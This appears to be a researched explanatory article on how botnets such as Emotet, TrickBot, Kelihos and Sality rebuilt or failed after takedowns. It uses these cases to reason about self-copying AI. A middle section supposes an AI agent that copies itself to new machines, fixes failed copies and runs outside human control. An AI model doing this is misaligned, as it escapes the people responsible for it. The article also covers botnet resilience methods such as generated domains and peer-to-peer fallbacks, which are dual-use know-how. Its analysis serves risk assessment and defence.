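# How human-operated botnets rebuild after takedowns, and what this shows about self-copying AI

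## Worms, botnets and the people who run them

Emotet was Windows malware that criminals used to break into computers around the world. It appeared in 2014 as a tool for stealing bank logins, and its owners later turned it into a service that sold access to infected machines. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled it. German police sent a removal file through those servers, and on 25 April 2021 the file uninstalled Emotet from the machines it had reached, as SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* describes. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) says this wiped out the entire network.

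In November Emotet was spreading again. On the evening of Sunday the 14th, researchers watching TrickBot, a separate malware network, saw it try to install Emotet code compiled about half an hour earlier. The new code appeared to encrypt its traffic differently, according to cyber.wtf's *tl;dr* (2021). Somebody still had the source code, had altered it, set up new control servers and made an arrangement with the people behind TrickBot. A stray copy that the police had missed could not have done this.

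### Worms, bots and loaders

A worm is a program that, once released, copies itself from machine to machine without human help, using methods its author fixed when writing it. One example is WannaCry, which struck computers in 150 countries in 2017.

A botnet is a network of infected computers, called bots. Its operator is the person or group that controls the network, maintains its code and profits from it. The bots fetch instructions from a command-and-control server, and the computers' owners typically notice nothing.

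Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, saw this traffic from the operator's side when they took over a botnet called Torpig for ten days. Each infection began with a program named Mebroot, which wrote itself into the part of the disk that a computer reads before Windows starts. Mebroot did no harm by itself. Every two hours it contacted its server, reported which modules it was running and downloaded any updates. Those modules made up Torpig, which stole passwords and card numbers and uploaded them to another server every twenty minutes. Bots in this design always initiate contact, so anyone who replies from the expected address in the expected format can control them, which is how the researchers took over Torpig.

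Malware that installs other malware, as Mebroot does, is called a loader. Many loaders are used to install malware for paying customers. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a pay-per-install trade in which operators rent out access to their networks, and gives the example of Upatre, which only delivers other malware. Emotet was a loader on a far larger scale. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) puts it among the biggest in the criminal world, with several hundred servers that managed infected machines, spread the malware to new ones and served other criminal groups.

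A program can copy itself like a worm and still have an operator. Dorkbot, another network in the study by Ife and colleagues, was a family of worms that spread through USB sticks and instant messages. The machines it infected also formed botnets that distributed other people's malware. Emotet could spread by itself between computers once it was inside an office network.

Published botnet sizes are hard to compare. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* gives 1.6 million infected computers, while the German police reported that more than 50,000 systems had been redirected to police servers by April 2021. Much of the gap must come from the period covered, since the American figure includes every computer that appeared infected over nine and a half months. Some of the rest may come from the counting method, because investigators identified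 those computers by internet address, and one machine can use many addresses. When Stone-Gross and colleagues controlled Torpig, about 180,000 infected machines contacted their server from more than 1.2 million addresses.

### One infection, from invoice to ransom

Lake City, a Florida town of 12,000 people, went through the whole sequence in 2019. Employees at the city clerk's office, the water plant and the airport clicked on emails that mentioned an invoice and seemed to come from people they knew. One email referred to an earlier conversation, the city's former IT director recalled in *When Ransomware Cripples a City, Who's to Blame?*, a New York Times article reprinted by Pulse Uganda. Emotet's operators came to use this trick routinely. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the malware stole messages from the mail programs of infected computers,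 and its operators then sent fake replies to those messages.

The attached document installed Emotet. Gizmodo's *Florida City Fires IT Employee After Paying $460,000 Bitcoin Ransom to Hackers* reports that Emotet brought in TrickBot and then Ryuk, ransomware that encrypts files so its users can demand money for the key. None of this was visible at first. The IT director took the network offline and wiped the computers of the people who had reported the emails. A few weeks later, on Monday 10 June, staff arrived to find the files encrypted and the phones, email and photocopiers not working.

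A later case shows more clearly what intruders do during such a quiet interval. The DFIR Report's *Emotet Strikes Again* (2022) follows a break-in of June 2022 that began when one user double-clicked a shortcut file, which downloaded Emotet. Over the next eight days the intruders mapped the network, moved from machine to machine with Cobalt Strike (a commercial tool for simulated attacks that criminals also use), installed ordinary remote-support software so they could reconnect when they wanted, copied data out, and finally released ransomware across the whole network. After Emotet made the first entry, people decided which machines to move to and when to release the ransomware.

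Lake City's backups were on the same network as the originals, so the attack locked both. The city's insurer hired a negotiator, who settled on a ransom of 42 bitcoins, then worth about $460,000. The city paid $10,000 of that as its deductible. Even with the key, recovery took about 12 hours per terabyte, and the attack had locked about 16 terabytes. Pulse Uganda's *They paid nearly a half million in ransom. Where's the data?* reported that much of the data was still inaccessible nearly a month after the attack.

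### Who does the work, and who is paid

That attack used three programs, but it is less certain how many groups were involved. *Ryuk Update* (2020), a briefing from the US health department (HHS), reports two views. The security company CrowdStrike traced Ryuk to a cell within the group that developed TrickBot, and linked that group to Emotet's. FireEye, a competitor, had not concluded that one group was behind all the Ryuk attacks that followed TrickBot infections. So a botnet's "customer" may be a stranger who rents access or a member of the group that runs it, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

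A botnet depends on its operators, who decide what to install and for whom, and who pay for the servers. According to figures from Britain's National Crime Agency, quoted in Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021), Emotet's group moved $10.5 million through a single virtual-currency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure over the same period. The $10.5 million is not a measure of profit, and the group may have used other platforms. Still, the infrastructure cost about five cents for every dollar that passed through that one platform, so the equipment that police can seize was a small expense for the operators who had to replace it.

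Developers write and repair the code. The best evidence about them comes from the TrickBot prosecutions. iTnews' *Alleged Trickbot malware coder charged in US court* lists developers, financial controllers, managers who recruited programmers, and the spammers and phishers who got the program onto victims' machines. Dark Reading's *Trickbot Investigation Shows Details of Massive Cybercrime Effort* adds freelance developers and "pay-as-you-go money mules", who move stolen funds and are paid by the job. One developer, a 55-year-old Latvian named Alla Witte, allegedly hosted copies of TrickBot on her personal web domain. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that she pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer fraud and was sentenced to 32 months. In September 2023, the American and British governments sanctioned nearly a dozen TrickBot members, including administrators, managers, developers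 and coders, and the US Treasury referred to the group's "management and procurement" (RFE/RL, 2023).

Spammers bring in new victims, but Emotet's bots did most of this work themselves. An infected computer sent a dozen or more emails a minute, and in Unit 42's laboratory it started 35 to 45 minutes after infection. Each new bot helped infect more computers, and the operators only had to supply the wording, attachments and links.

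Customers turn access into money, and they make the largest sums in the chain. HHS puts Ryuk's takings at $4.7 million between August 2018 and January 2019, and cites the ransomware negotiator Coveware as saying that Ryuk payments were often ten times those of its peers. British officials estimate that the TrickBot gang, which both used its access and sold it, extorted at least $180 million. Customers who make this much have a reason to want their supplier back. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* reports that researchers at the security firm AdvIntel believed the operators of the Conti ransomware had a large influence on Emotet's return.

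Whether a takedown lasts depends heavily on which of the people behind the botnet it affects. After a server is seized, the operator needs a few weeks' work and some money to recover, but the developer still has the source code and the customer still wants access to the networks of hospitals and town halls. An arrest can remove a developer or a manager but leave the bots running.

### What happens when copying fails

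Attempts to spread fail constantly, for example when a mail filter blocks an attachment, a software company fixes a vulnerability, or police seize a server. Replicators fall into three kinds, depending on how they respond to such failures.

A worm keeps using the same method. Its author may have built in some variety, as is common in botnet programs. Emotet, for example, gave its file a different digital fingerprint on each infected machine, so that a scanner that recognized one copy would miss the next. But the program makes these changes by a fixed rule, whether or not scanners have caught earlier copies, and it can't detect when something other than its fingerprint is stopping it.

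A botnet's operators can keep changing how they deliver their malware, as Unit 42 found when it tracked Emotet's emails for the eleven weeks after the botnet's return. In mid-November 2021 the emails carried Word files, Excel files or locked archives. About a week later the operators inserted an extra disguised script between the document and the malware. On 30 November they switched to links that abused App Installer, a Windows feature for installing software straight from a web server, and hosted the files on Microsoft's own cloud. Microsoft quickly shut those servers down and later disabled the feature. The operators sent at least one more wave of the same kind in December, then switched mostly to Excel spreadsheets. The spam stopped after 24 December and resumed on 11 January, apparently because the operators were on holiday.

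Copying can be called intelligence-backed replication when it is sustained by an agent that notices failures and changes the method. So far that agent has always been human. The software on the infected machines could be quite simple because a person elsewhere was reading the results and deciding what to try next.

An AI agent might do that part too. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can pursue a task over many steps. If such an agent could copy itself to a new machine and a copy failed to start, the agent might read the error, work out the cause and try another route without an operator. An agent that ran and acted outside the control of any person responsible for it would be a rogue AI in the sense used here. How much of an operator's work AI agents can do is an empirical question, and that work includes more than fixing failed copies. Emotet's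 operators also rented servers, moved money, hired people and kept on good terms with another gang.

People who estimate the risk from rogue AI have few direct cases, so they must reason from past replicators and choose which ones to count. Worms could not respond to what defenders did. Some botnets came back after police had dismantled them, but they were run by people who needed an income and could be bribed, frightened or arrested. These recoveries could be read as a warning, because they show what copying can survive when something intelligent directs it, or as a reassurance, because the intelligence was human every time and the software did not recover without it. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what the operators had left after each takedown, what they did with it, and which of those steps required a person.

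## What a takedown removes and what it leaves

Most takedowns leave the computers infected, because there are too many, in too many countries, to clean one by one. Defenders instead try to cut off the channel every bot needs to receive orders. In *Beheading Hydras* (2013), Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues made what they believed was the first systematic attempt to measure whether this works. If it does, the spam and attacks stop even though the malware remains. How long they stop for depends first on how the bots look for their operator.

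### How a bot finds its orders

The simplest malware contains the numerical internet address of a server. If the hosting company switches that server off, the bot keeps trying an address that no longer responds. Many operators store a domain name instead. The bot looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the server's current address. An operator who loses a server can rent another and point the name at it, and the bots will connect to the new server without any change to their code.

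Malware can also carry a fallback in case its usual servers stop responding. The simplest is a stored list of backup addresses or domain names. A defender who has a copy of the malware can find that list and block everything on it.

Algorithmically generated names are harder to block. The malware computes a new set of domain names from an input such as the date. The operator can run the same calculation and has to register only one of the names, while the defender has to block them all. Later versions of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers, generated 50,000 names a day. A coalition of companies and internet authorities reconstructed the algorithm and registered the names in advance, which required the cooperation of domain registries around the world.

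A third fallback is peer-to-peer communication, in which bots pass orders to one another without a server. Some botnets use this as their main channel. MalwareTech's *The Kelihos Botnet* (2017) explains how it worked in Kelihos, a spam botnet. Each new bot carried a list of "supernodes", infected machines that accept connections from outside. The bot contacted one of them and the two swapped lists. Each bot repeated the swap often enough to keep its list current.

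Operators can combine these fallbacks. In *SoK* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues analyzed the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, which stole banking passwords. A bot that had gone seven days without an update tried a set of stored addresses. If those failed, it tried domain names from a pool of 1,000 that its algorithm generated each week. More recently, operators have also published server addresses on blockchains, where no registrar can delete them.

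### Seizing servers and redirecting names

To seize a botnet's servers, police need to know where all of them are and have legal power over each host. According to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns*, in March 2011 US Marshals seized the servers of Rustock, which at one point sent nearly half of the world's spam, from five hosting providers in seven American cities. Seizure is easier when the servers are concentrated in one country. In June 2026 the Dutch cyber security centre NCSC (2026) reported action against 200 servers in the Netherlands that controlled at least 17 million infected devices.

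The method fails when the operator still has some way to tell the bots about a new server. In 2008 other networks cut off McColo, a hosting company that served several botnets, and spam fell by about two-thirds. Nadji and colleagues describe how spam returned to normal as the botnets moved to other hosts. For bots that found their servers by domain name, the operator only had to point the name at a new server.

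A defender can close that route by using a court order or a registrar's agreement to point the botnet's domains at a sinkhole, a server that receives the bots' calls but passes on no orders from the operator. The sinkhole also records which machines are calling, so internet providers can warn their owners. In May 2025, the operation against Lumma, a password-stealing program, redirected more than 1,300 domains to Microsoft's sinkholes (Albanian Daily News, *Europol and Microsoft Disrupt World’s Largest Infostealer Lumma*, 2025).

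To take control of a botnet's domains, the defender needs a complete list of them, including any the malware will generate later, and registrars who can be trusted. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, regained control of domains by bribing a registrar.

### Sending bots a removal order

A defender who controls a botnet's servers can use them to send commands to the malware. In April 2011 the FBI replaced the servers of a botnet called Coreflood with its own and used them to shut down the malware on victims' machines. Ten years later, the German police went further with Emotet and uninstalled the malware.

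This requires knowing the format of the botnet's commands and being able to issue one that the bots will accept. Many operators guard against outsiders by signing each command with a secret key, and their bots ignore anything that lacks a valid digital signature. Storm, a peer-to-peer botnet from 2007, had no such protection, and researchers showed that anyone could make its bots run any program. By late 2012, every active peer-to-peer botnet that Rossow and colleagues examined signed its commands. Bots in a few of them would still accept a genuine old command if someone sent it again, but that helps only if the operator has already issued a useful one.

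Even a valid removal order misses machines that are switched off or can no longer reach the server. It also removes only the malware it was written for, so any ransomware or password stealer that a loader has already installed stays on the machine.

### Corrupting a peer-to-peer network's contact lists

A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server to seize, but defenders can infiltrate it by joining the network. Each bot has to keep accepting new contacts because its existing ones may go offline at any time, and it has no reliable way to check that a new contact is really an infected machine.

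In the process Rossow and colleagues describe, defenders first add their own machines, called sinkholes, to as many bots' contact lists as possible. They then remove or corrupt the other entries until each list contains only sinkholes. Finally, they block any fallback that would let the bots reconnect.

All of this requires detailed knowledge of the botnet's private protocol, which researchers have to work out from the malware. It also requires reaching machines behind firewalls or home routers that block outside connections. These made up 60 to 87 per cent of the machines that Rossow and colleagues listed by requesting contact lists from bots. They could be reached only indirectly, when they connected to a sinkhole or received its address from another bot.

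The last step matters most for a botnet like the peer-to-peer Zeus. Rossow and colleagues judged that any sinkholing of it would be temporary while its generated domain names still worked. In 2014 the operation against GameOver Zeus, as this version was known, attacked the peer-to-peer network and the domain names at the same time. According to CrowdStrike, defenders reconstructed the algorithm that generated the names and sinkholed the ones it would produce, while a contact list they controlled spread from bot to bot. They also disrupted the operator's servers so that he could not fight back during the first few hours.

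### Arresting people and following the money

Takedown methods other than arrest leave the operator free to start again. An arrest requires a name, evidence that will stand up in court, and a suspect in a country that will extradite or prosecute him. In 2017 police arrested Pyotr Levashov and defenders sinkholed Kelihos in the same operation. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies him as the main figure behind Kelihos and its predecessors, Waledac and Storm (which appeared in 2007).

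People who already have a botnet's code can still use it after its operator is arrested. Dutch police seized 143 servers of the Bredolab botnet in October 2010 and arrested the man running it, but a security company kept finding new Bredolab samples.

Police now often combine these measures under the name Operation Endgame, a series of international actions that began in May 2024. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports that in one week of May 2025, authorities took down more than 300 servers, seized over €3 million in cryptocurrency and obtained international arrest warrants for 20 people, though a warrant does not always lead to an arrest. National Technology News' *Europol leads global strike on cybercrime networks* reports that in November 2025 the campaign disrupted more than 1,025 servers and led to one arrest. The infrastructure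 held several million stolen credentials.

Seized records can also lead police to a botnet's customers. An operator known as "Superstar" sold access to infected machines and kept a database of buyers. Europol obtained the database, and police made arrests and searched houses, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*.

### A test of three domain takedowns

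Police and companies usually announce a takedown as a success on the day it happens. Nadji and colleagues built a system called rza to check such claims independently by searching afterwards for servers the defenders had missed.

The system starts with the domain names in the court order. It uses a passive DNS database, which in this case recorded successful lookups by customers of a large North American internet provider, to find the IP addresses those names pointed to in the week before the takedown. It then collects every other name that pointed to the same addresses. The idea is that domain names are cheap and servers cost more, so an operator who keeps changing names will often reuse the same servers.

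This includes legitimate websites that share a server, so the researchers dropped the 10,000 most popular sites and picked out two narrower groups: domain names that known malware had contacted and domain names with a poor reputation score.

The researchers also ran the malware in a laboratory and made its servers appear unreachable. If a sample contacted only the same addresses as before, it had no fallback. If it tried a few new ones and then stopped, it had a list of backup addresses. If it kept trying new ones for as long as it ran, it was generating domain names or looking for peers. The test was right for 97 per cent of the 595 samples whose fallbacks the researchers already knew.

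To score a takedown they compared lookups, as a rough stand-in for the number of infected machines, over the 14 days around it:

$$\text{improvement ratio} = \frac{\text{median daily lookups of the names rza found}}{\text{median daily lookups of the names the takedown targeted}}$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the defenders missed busy parts of the botnet.

For the September 2011 action against Kelihos, the ratio for names linked to malware was 0.91, and the researchers called the takedown largely a success. The ratio for names with a poor reputation was 5.7, so other suspicious domains on the same servers survived. New versions of Kelihos still appeared soon afterwards. The 168 samples from before the takedown contained a peer-to-peer fallback, which the researchers thought might have helped the botnet recover. Rossow and colleagues instead describe peer contact as the main channel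 and domain names as the backup. If they are right, the lookups measured only the backup channel.

The March 2012 action against a Zeus botnet was messier. None of the 2,825 malware samples could generate new domains or find peers, so seizing domains should have been enough. Microsoft began redirecting domains before the date in the court order and redirected many that the order did not list. Traffic to another organization's sinkhole fell when Microsoft acted, which suggests that two groups of defenders were competing for the same domains. Even compared with all the domains that pointed to Microsoft's sinkhole, domains with a poor reputation had a ratio of 2.2.

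The 3322.org case had the worst result. In September 2012, Microsoft tried to stop a botnet called Nitol by taking over the directory service for every address ending in 3322.org and redirecting those it judged malicious. The others kept working, now on Microsoft's professional-grade service. The ratio was 13.8 for names linked to malware and 19 for names with a poor reputation. It was 655 for all names on the same servers, but that figure is not very informative because, by the researchers' own rough standard, only about 6 per cent of those names were probably malicious.

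In April 2013 the team ran the system on 45 active botnets and concluded that 42 could probably be disabled just by seizing their domain names. Of those 42, 25 had no fallback and 17 had a reserve list of domain names that defenders could also seize. Of the other three, two could fall back on newly generated domain names and one on peer-to-peer connections between infected machines.

That estimate applies to the malware of 2013, and the sample likely favors the method, since the security company Damballa was already tracking all 45 by their domains. The laboratory test shows what a given program will do when its servers disappear, but not what its owner will do next. The owner might send out a new version before the defenders have finished, or pay someone to infect new machines. Kelihos came back without being well defended. After defenders sinkholed its second version in March 2012, the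 operators abandoned that version within a week and moved to a third, according to the security company Sophos (2012), which also found that they spread the malware through pay-per-install schemes. Rossow and colleagues thought the third version could be sinkholed in the same way as the first two.

### The sinkholing of Sality

Sality was nearly the opposite, a botnet with a sturdy design and an operator who seldom had to do anything. It began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied those files over networks or on USB sticks. A peer-to-peer version appeared in 2008 and kept infecting machines on its own. The operator used it to install other people's malware and, for the last eight years, mainly a program called EggJagger. When a victim copied a cryptocurrency address to make a payment, EggJagger replaced that address with the operator's own.

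Each bot kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that other bots could contact directly, and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Super peers gained reputation by answering and were eventually dropped from the list if they didn't. Bots would not replace a high-reputation contact with a newcomer. Rossow and colleagues got many bots to accept their own machines but found no way to remove trusted contacts from the lists of bots behind firewalls. In 2013 they called the design "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

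On 31 August 2026 defenders sinkholed Sality anyway. Tillmann Werner, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, worked on the operation at CrowdStrike. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that he called it the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever conducted.

CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that defenders could join Sality's network as ordinary peers because its bots accepted any publicly reachable machine that answered correctly. The defenders used the regular check to invalidate the genuine entries in the super peers' lists and replaced them with sinkholes. Most of the other bots were behind firewalls, so the defenders had to wait for them to contact a sinkhole, which then cleared their lists too. Meanwhile, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against the domains from which bots might still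 have downloaded new malware.

The operator could not easily have repaired the weakness. CrowdStrike argues that a new version of Sality would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, which would have split the botnet instead of upgrading it. Earlier measurements fit this. Sality's version 4 fixed a serious flaw in version 3, yet in November 2012 Rossow and colleagues counted about 912,000 internet addresses a day on version 3 and 96,000 on version 4.

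By the time of the takedown, only a little over 15,000 machines were still infected with Sality. *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (The Sofia Globe, 2026) reports Europol's estimate that the botnet had up to one million machines at its peak, so it had lost nearly all of them before anyone sinkholed it. Europol also linked 11 million internet addresses to Sality over the years, which Kapko (2026) probably misread as 11 million infected devices in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*.

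Kapko also reports that the operation left the botnet "irrecoverable". That may be true of these 15,000 machines, but the malware already on them still runs. EggJagger can swap an address without new commands, so it may keep sending victims' payments to the operator until someone removes it. Infected files can presumably still infect other computers. Police have not arrested anyone, and the operator still has the code and whatever remains of his cryptocurrency, which CrowdStrike valued at about $1.35 million at its peak in January 2025. Five weeks after the operation, it is too early to know whether he will build something else.

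### Which methods reach which assets

Sality's operator lost his bots and some domains. The table sets out what each method can take from operators in general.

| Asset | Methods that reach it | What the operator may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | A removal order cleans them. Domain sinkholes and corrupted contact lists only cut them off. | Machines the defenders could not reach, and other malware already installed |
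| Servers | Seizure, or disconnection by the host | The money and knowledge to rent more |
| Source code | None reliably. A search during an arrest may give police a copy. | Every other copy |
| Email-sending systems | Whatever reaches the bots, if bots send the mail. Seizure, if rented servers do. | Address lists, stolen messages and templates saved elsewhere |
| Stolen data | Server seizure gives police a copy and may cut off the operator's access. | Anything already downloaded or sold |
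| Money | Freezing accounts and seizing cryptocurrency | Funds that police cannot find or unlock |
| Partners | Arrests, sometimes through seized customer records | Partners whom police cannot identify or reach |
| Skilled people | Arrest | Colleagues still at large, often in countries that will not extradite them |

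## Emotet and TrickBot after their takedowns

Emotet came back in November 2021 through TrickBot, which was available only because it had survived its own takedown thirteen months earlier. Check Point researchers Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) describe TrickBot as the successor to Dyre, whose operators the Russian authorities had arrested. TrickBot appeared in 2016 with code that closely resembled Dyre's. Its developers split it into more than 20 modules that they could update separately, for jobs such as stealing browser passwords or moving through an office network. By October 2020 it had infected over a million devices, according to Microsoft (2020).

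### The two operations against TrickBot

On 12 October 2020 Microsoft announced that it had obtained a court order against TrickBot and was working with telecommunications companies to cut off its control servers. Microsoft wanted to make it harder for anyone to use ransomware to disrupt the US presidential election, which was three weeks away. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* reports that US Cyber Command, the American military's offensive cyber arm, ran a separate operation at the same time. Because the two overlapped, outsiders can't easily tell which one caused a particular outage.

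Microsoft was too optimistic when it said at first that TrickBot's operators could no longer start new infections or activate ransomware they had already installed. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that the botnet was not completely disabled, and several security companies saw little effect from the takedown in the first days, although one of them soon noticed signs that it was working.

The often-repeated figure that TrickBot lost 94 per cent of its core servers comes from Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020), published eight days after the first announcement. Microsoft disabled 62 of the 69 servers on its initial list. The operators then tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. In total, it disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94 per cent.

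Nearly half the servers in that total were therefore replacements. In less than a week the operators had found almost as many new servers as they had lost, and they lost the new ones only because Microsoft kept looking for them. The company returned to court as new servers appeared. In some cases it found a server, identified the hosting company, worked out the legal basis and had the machine switched off in under three hours, and one host acted within six minutes of being told.

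Seven of the eight servers still running on 18 October were hacked routers and similar devices. An internet provider can't simply disconnect a router that a customer needs, so it has to remove the malware while legitimate traffic keeps flowing.

The operators also lost time with each replacement, since a new server is useless until the bots connect to it. Microsoft believed they were now spending most of their effort on rebuilding and had little left for new attacks. It also found them trying to get a rival criminal group to deliver malware that TrickBot would normally have installed. Microsoft had promised to keep up the pressure until election day, 3 November, and said its goal had always been to disrupt TrickBot during that period.

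Over the following 11 months, Ladutska and colleagues found more than 140,000 TrickBot victims in 149 countries. TrickBot was the most common malware in Check Point's rankings in May, June and September 2021. The victim count shows that TrickBot was again infecting computers on a large scale. Check Point gives no matching figure for the months before the takedown, so the count can't be used to measure how much Microsoft and Cyber Command damaged the botnet.

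The same data suggest that defenders had stopped trying to take the servers down. TrickBot's operators labelled each batch of infections as a campaign, and eight server addresses appeared in as many as 61 campaigns each. All eight had been in use for at least five months, whereas in October 2020 a new server might last a few hours. Four of the addresses belonged to Charter, an American broadband provider, so those servers may have been hacked routers of the kind Microsoft had found hardest to remove. Ladutska and colleagues concluded that taking a botnet down is easier than keeping it down.

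Of the 223 campaigns they tracked over six months, 129 ended in July 2021, which could suggest the opposite. But the number of victims kept rising, so they attributed the endings to the operators running fewer but larger campaigns.

### The removal of Emotet

Police got further inside Emotet's control system. Emotet's bots contacted an outer tier of servers, many of them hacked machines belonging to other people, which relayed the traffic to servers further back. In January 2021 the German police used their access to the second and third tiers to replace the copy of Emotet stored there with a file of their own. Hasherezade and Segura, writing for the security company Malwarebytes, quote an FBI affidavit that dates this to about 26 January. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bots were meant to fetch the file during an update that Emotet's operators had already scheduled. The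 file then kept the operators from reaching the infected machines.

It also contained the simple uninstaller that ran on 25 April. According to the Malwarebytes analysis quoted by SearchSecurity, the uninstaller deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that Emotet used to restart itself, tried and failed to move the program file to a temporary folder, and then quit.

Estimates of how many computers the uninstaller cleaned vary widely. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number due for cleaning at about one million, many times the German police's count of redirected systems. Segura said in Duo's *Law Enforcement Update Kills Emotet on Infected Devices* that police would know how many machines had fetched the file, but that the uninstaller might not have run on all of them three months later. Any machines it missed were of little use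 to the operators, who had lost the servers that controlled them.

What happened to the people behind Emotet is less clear. *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) reports that Ukrainian police caught two people who set up and managed Emotet's servers. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports only that the police had "identified" two citizens who took part, and that a police video showed officers raiding a home. Eurojust and Europol's joint announcement does not mention arrests. If the 2023 paper is right, the police caught two people who managed the servers, while others who could write the malware were still free.

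Some analysts expected Emotet to return. In January 2021, Kimberly Goody of the security company Mandiant said that Emotet's operators could use a partner such as TrickBot or Qakbot to rebuild it (Computer Weekly, *Why is Emotet back, and should we be worried about it?*, 2021). The same month, the threat-intelligence company Intel 471 warned that such groups probably already had some way to recover, and it repeated the warning in *How the new Emotet differs from previous versions* (2021). In the meantime, other loaders such as BazarLoader and IcedID took over part of Emotet's business.

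### Starting again from a partner's botnet

Emotet had relied on its own bots to send the emails that infected new machines. After the police cut off or cleaned all of those bots, the operators could still write new code and rent new servers, but they had no infected computers to send emails from.

TrickBot's operators had plenty of bots that already accepted orders to install other programs, so they could put Emotet on a machine without getting anyone to open an attachment or going through a mail filter. The police action against Emotet had not affected TrickBot's servers. Pascal Geenens of the security company Radware told Computer Weekly that Emotet's operators probably wanted to gain a large foothold quickly, after which the botnet could grow by itself again.

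Emotet usually installed TrickBot, as in the Lake City attack, but TrickBot had sometimes installed Emotet. Cryptolaemus, a group of researchers who track Emotet and had helped police take it down, called this arrangement "Operation Party Line" and told The Record they had known Emotet could return this way. According to Intel 471 (2022), TrickBot's operators gave their bots group tags, and in past campaigns only bots tagged "mors" had received orders to install Emotet. "Mors" was also the online name of the person who ran Emotet's spam operation, so he seems to have had his own section of TrickBot's network to use.

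The operators had prepared the servers in advance. The first sample that cyber.wtf recorded on 14 November already contained the addresses of 20 control servers. Cryptolaemus told The Record soon afterwards that it was not yet seeing spam. But on 15 November, Brad Duncan, a malware analyst, collected several Emotet emails, and a laboratory computer he infected began trying to send more. His *Emotet Returns* (2021) describes all of them as fake replies based on stolen conversations, presumably taken from computers that Emotet had infected earlier. Since the new botnet was a day old and had hardly had time to steal much mail, the operators had probably kept messages from before the takedown or obtained some from TrickBot's victims.

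TrickBot gave Emotet's operators only a small start, however. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by the network company Lumen's research arm, Black Lotus Labs, found a steady group of Emotet control servers from November 2021 onward but few bots until mid-January 2022. Even with TrickBot's help, the operators took much longer to find new victims than to rebuild their servers.

### What changed and what stayed the same

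Several research groups compared the new Emotet with the old one. The table combines the findings of Black Lotus Labs, Boyarchuk and colleagues, Duncan, Intel 471 and Trend Micro.

| Feature | Before January 2021 | After November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption keys | One RSA public key in each copy | Two elliptic-curve public keys, one for encryption and one for checking that data is genuine |
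| Connection to servers | Unencrypted HTTP | HTTPS |
| Sub-botnets | Three, known as epochs 1, 2 and 3 | Two new ones, epochs 4 and 5 |
| Bots used as relay servers | Up to 80 per cent of the control servers seen in 2019 | None seen by March 2022 |
| List of programs running on the victim's computer | Sent with the bot's first message | Collected afterwards by a separate module |
| Type of program | 32-bit | Moving to 64-bit from April 2022 |
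| Commands the bot understands | Seven | Six in the 32-bit version, five in the 64-bit version |
| Malware installed next | TrickBot, IcedID, Qakbot and others | Mainly Cobalt Strike, sometimes through another program called SystemBC |

The new keys were probably the most important defensive change. Police had controlled the old servers and could have copied any secret keys stored on them, but those keys would not have worked with the new bots. HTTPS also made the traffic harder to inspect. Some of the other changes look more like code cleanup. *Emotet Loader Technical Analysis* (2022) notes, for example, that the new version no longer compressed the data it sent.

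Because the new Emotet had separate sub-botnets, called epochs, its operators could have continued with one if police had seized the other's servers. They could also move bots between the two. Boyarchuk and colleagues extracted 328 server addresses from samples collected in the first half of 2022, and only one appeared in both epochs. Many of the addresses probably belonged to hacked web servers that relayed traffic, as in the old Emotet.

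The new network had no relay bots. In the old one, these were infected computers that opened a port on the owner's router and passed traffic between other bots and the operators. Black Lotus Labs couldn't tell whether the operators had abandoned relay bots for good or hadn't rebuilt them yet.

Much of the old Emotet survived. Its code used the same style of obfuscation (rearranging a program so that analysts struggle to follow it). Its bots still hid their messages in web cookies and contacted random-looking web addresses. The first emails carried the same three types of attachment, and the operators still had to persuade victims to let a document run a macro, a small program embedded in the file.

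Emotet's operators began changing how they delivered the malware in November and continued into the new year. Trend Micro found that by February 2022 they had switched to a different built-in Windows tool for starting the malware, and that they began writing server addresses in unusual number formats so that simple filters would miss them. Boyarchuk and colleagues counted nine waves of attacks between January and June.

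To measure how much these attacks differed, Boyarchuk and colleagues ran 19,791 samples in a test environment and recorded which programs each one started, and in what order. A typical sequence began with Excel and ended with a Windows tool loading Emotet. Counting the exact instructions given to each program, they found 20,955 different sequences, more than the number of samples because some behaved differently on Windows 7 and Windows 10. But the programs ran in only 139 distinct orders, and four of those accounted for about 80 per cent of the samples. Most of the variation was superficial and of a kind that software can generate automatically. The attacks became more varied in the second half of January. The researchers thought this might be an attempt to avoid detection, or the work of many affiliates spreading Emotet in their own ways.

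The operators also seem to have tested updates before releasing them widely. On 7 June they sent epoch 4 a new module for stealing credit card details, and almost a week later they sent it to epoch 5. In mid-May they changed how Emotet stored its list of servers. This broke the researchers' automated tracking system, which collected no updates for two weeks until the researchers repaired it.

### Conti's part in the return

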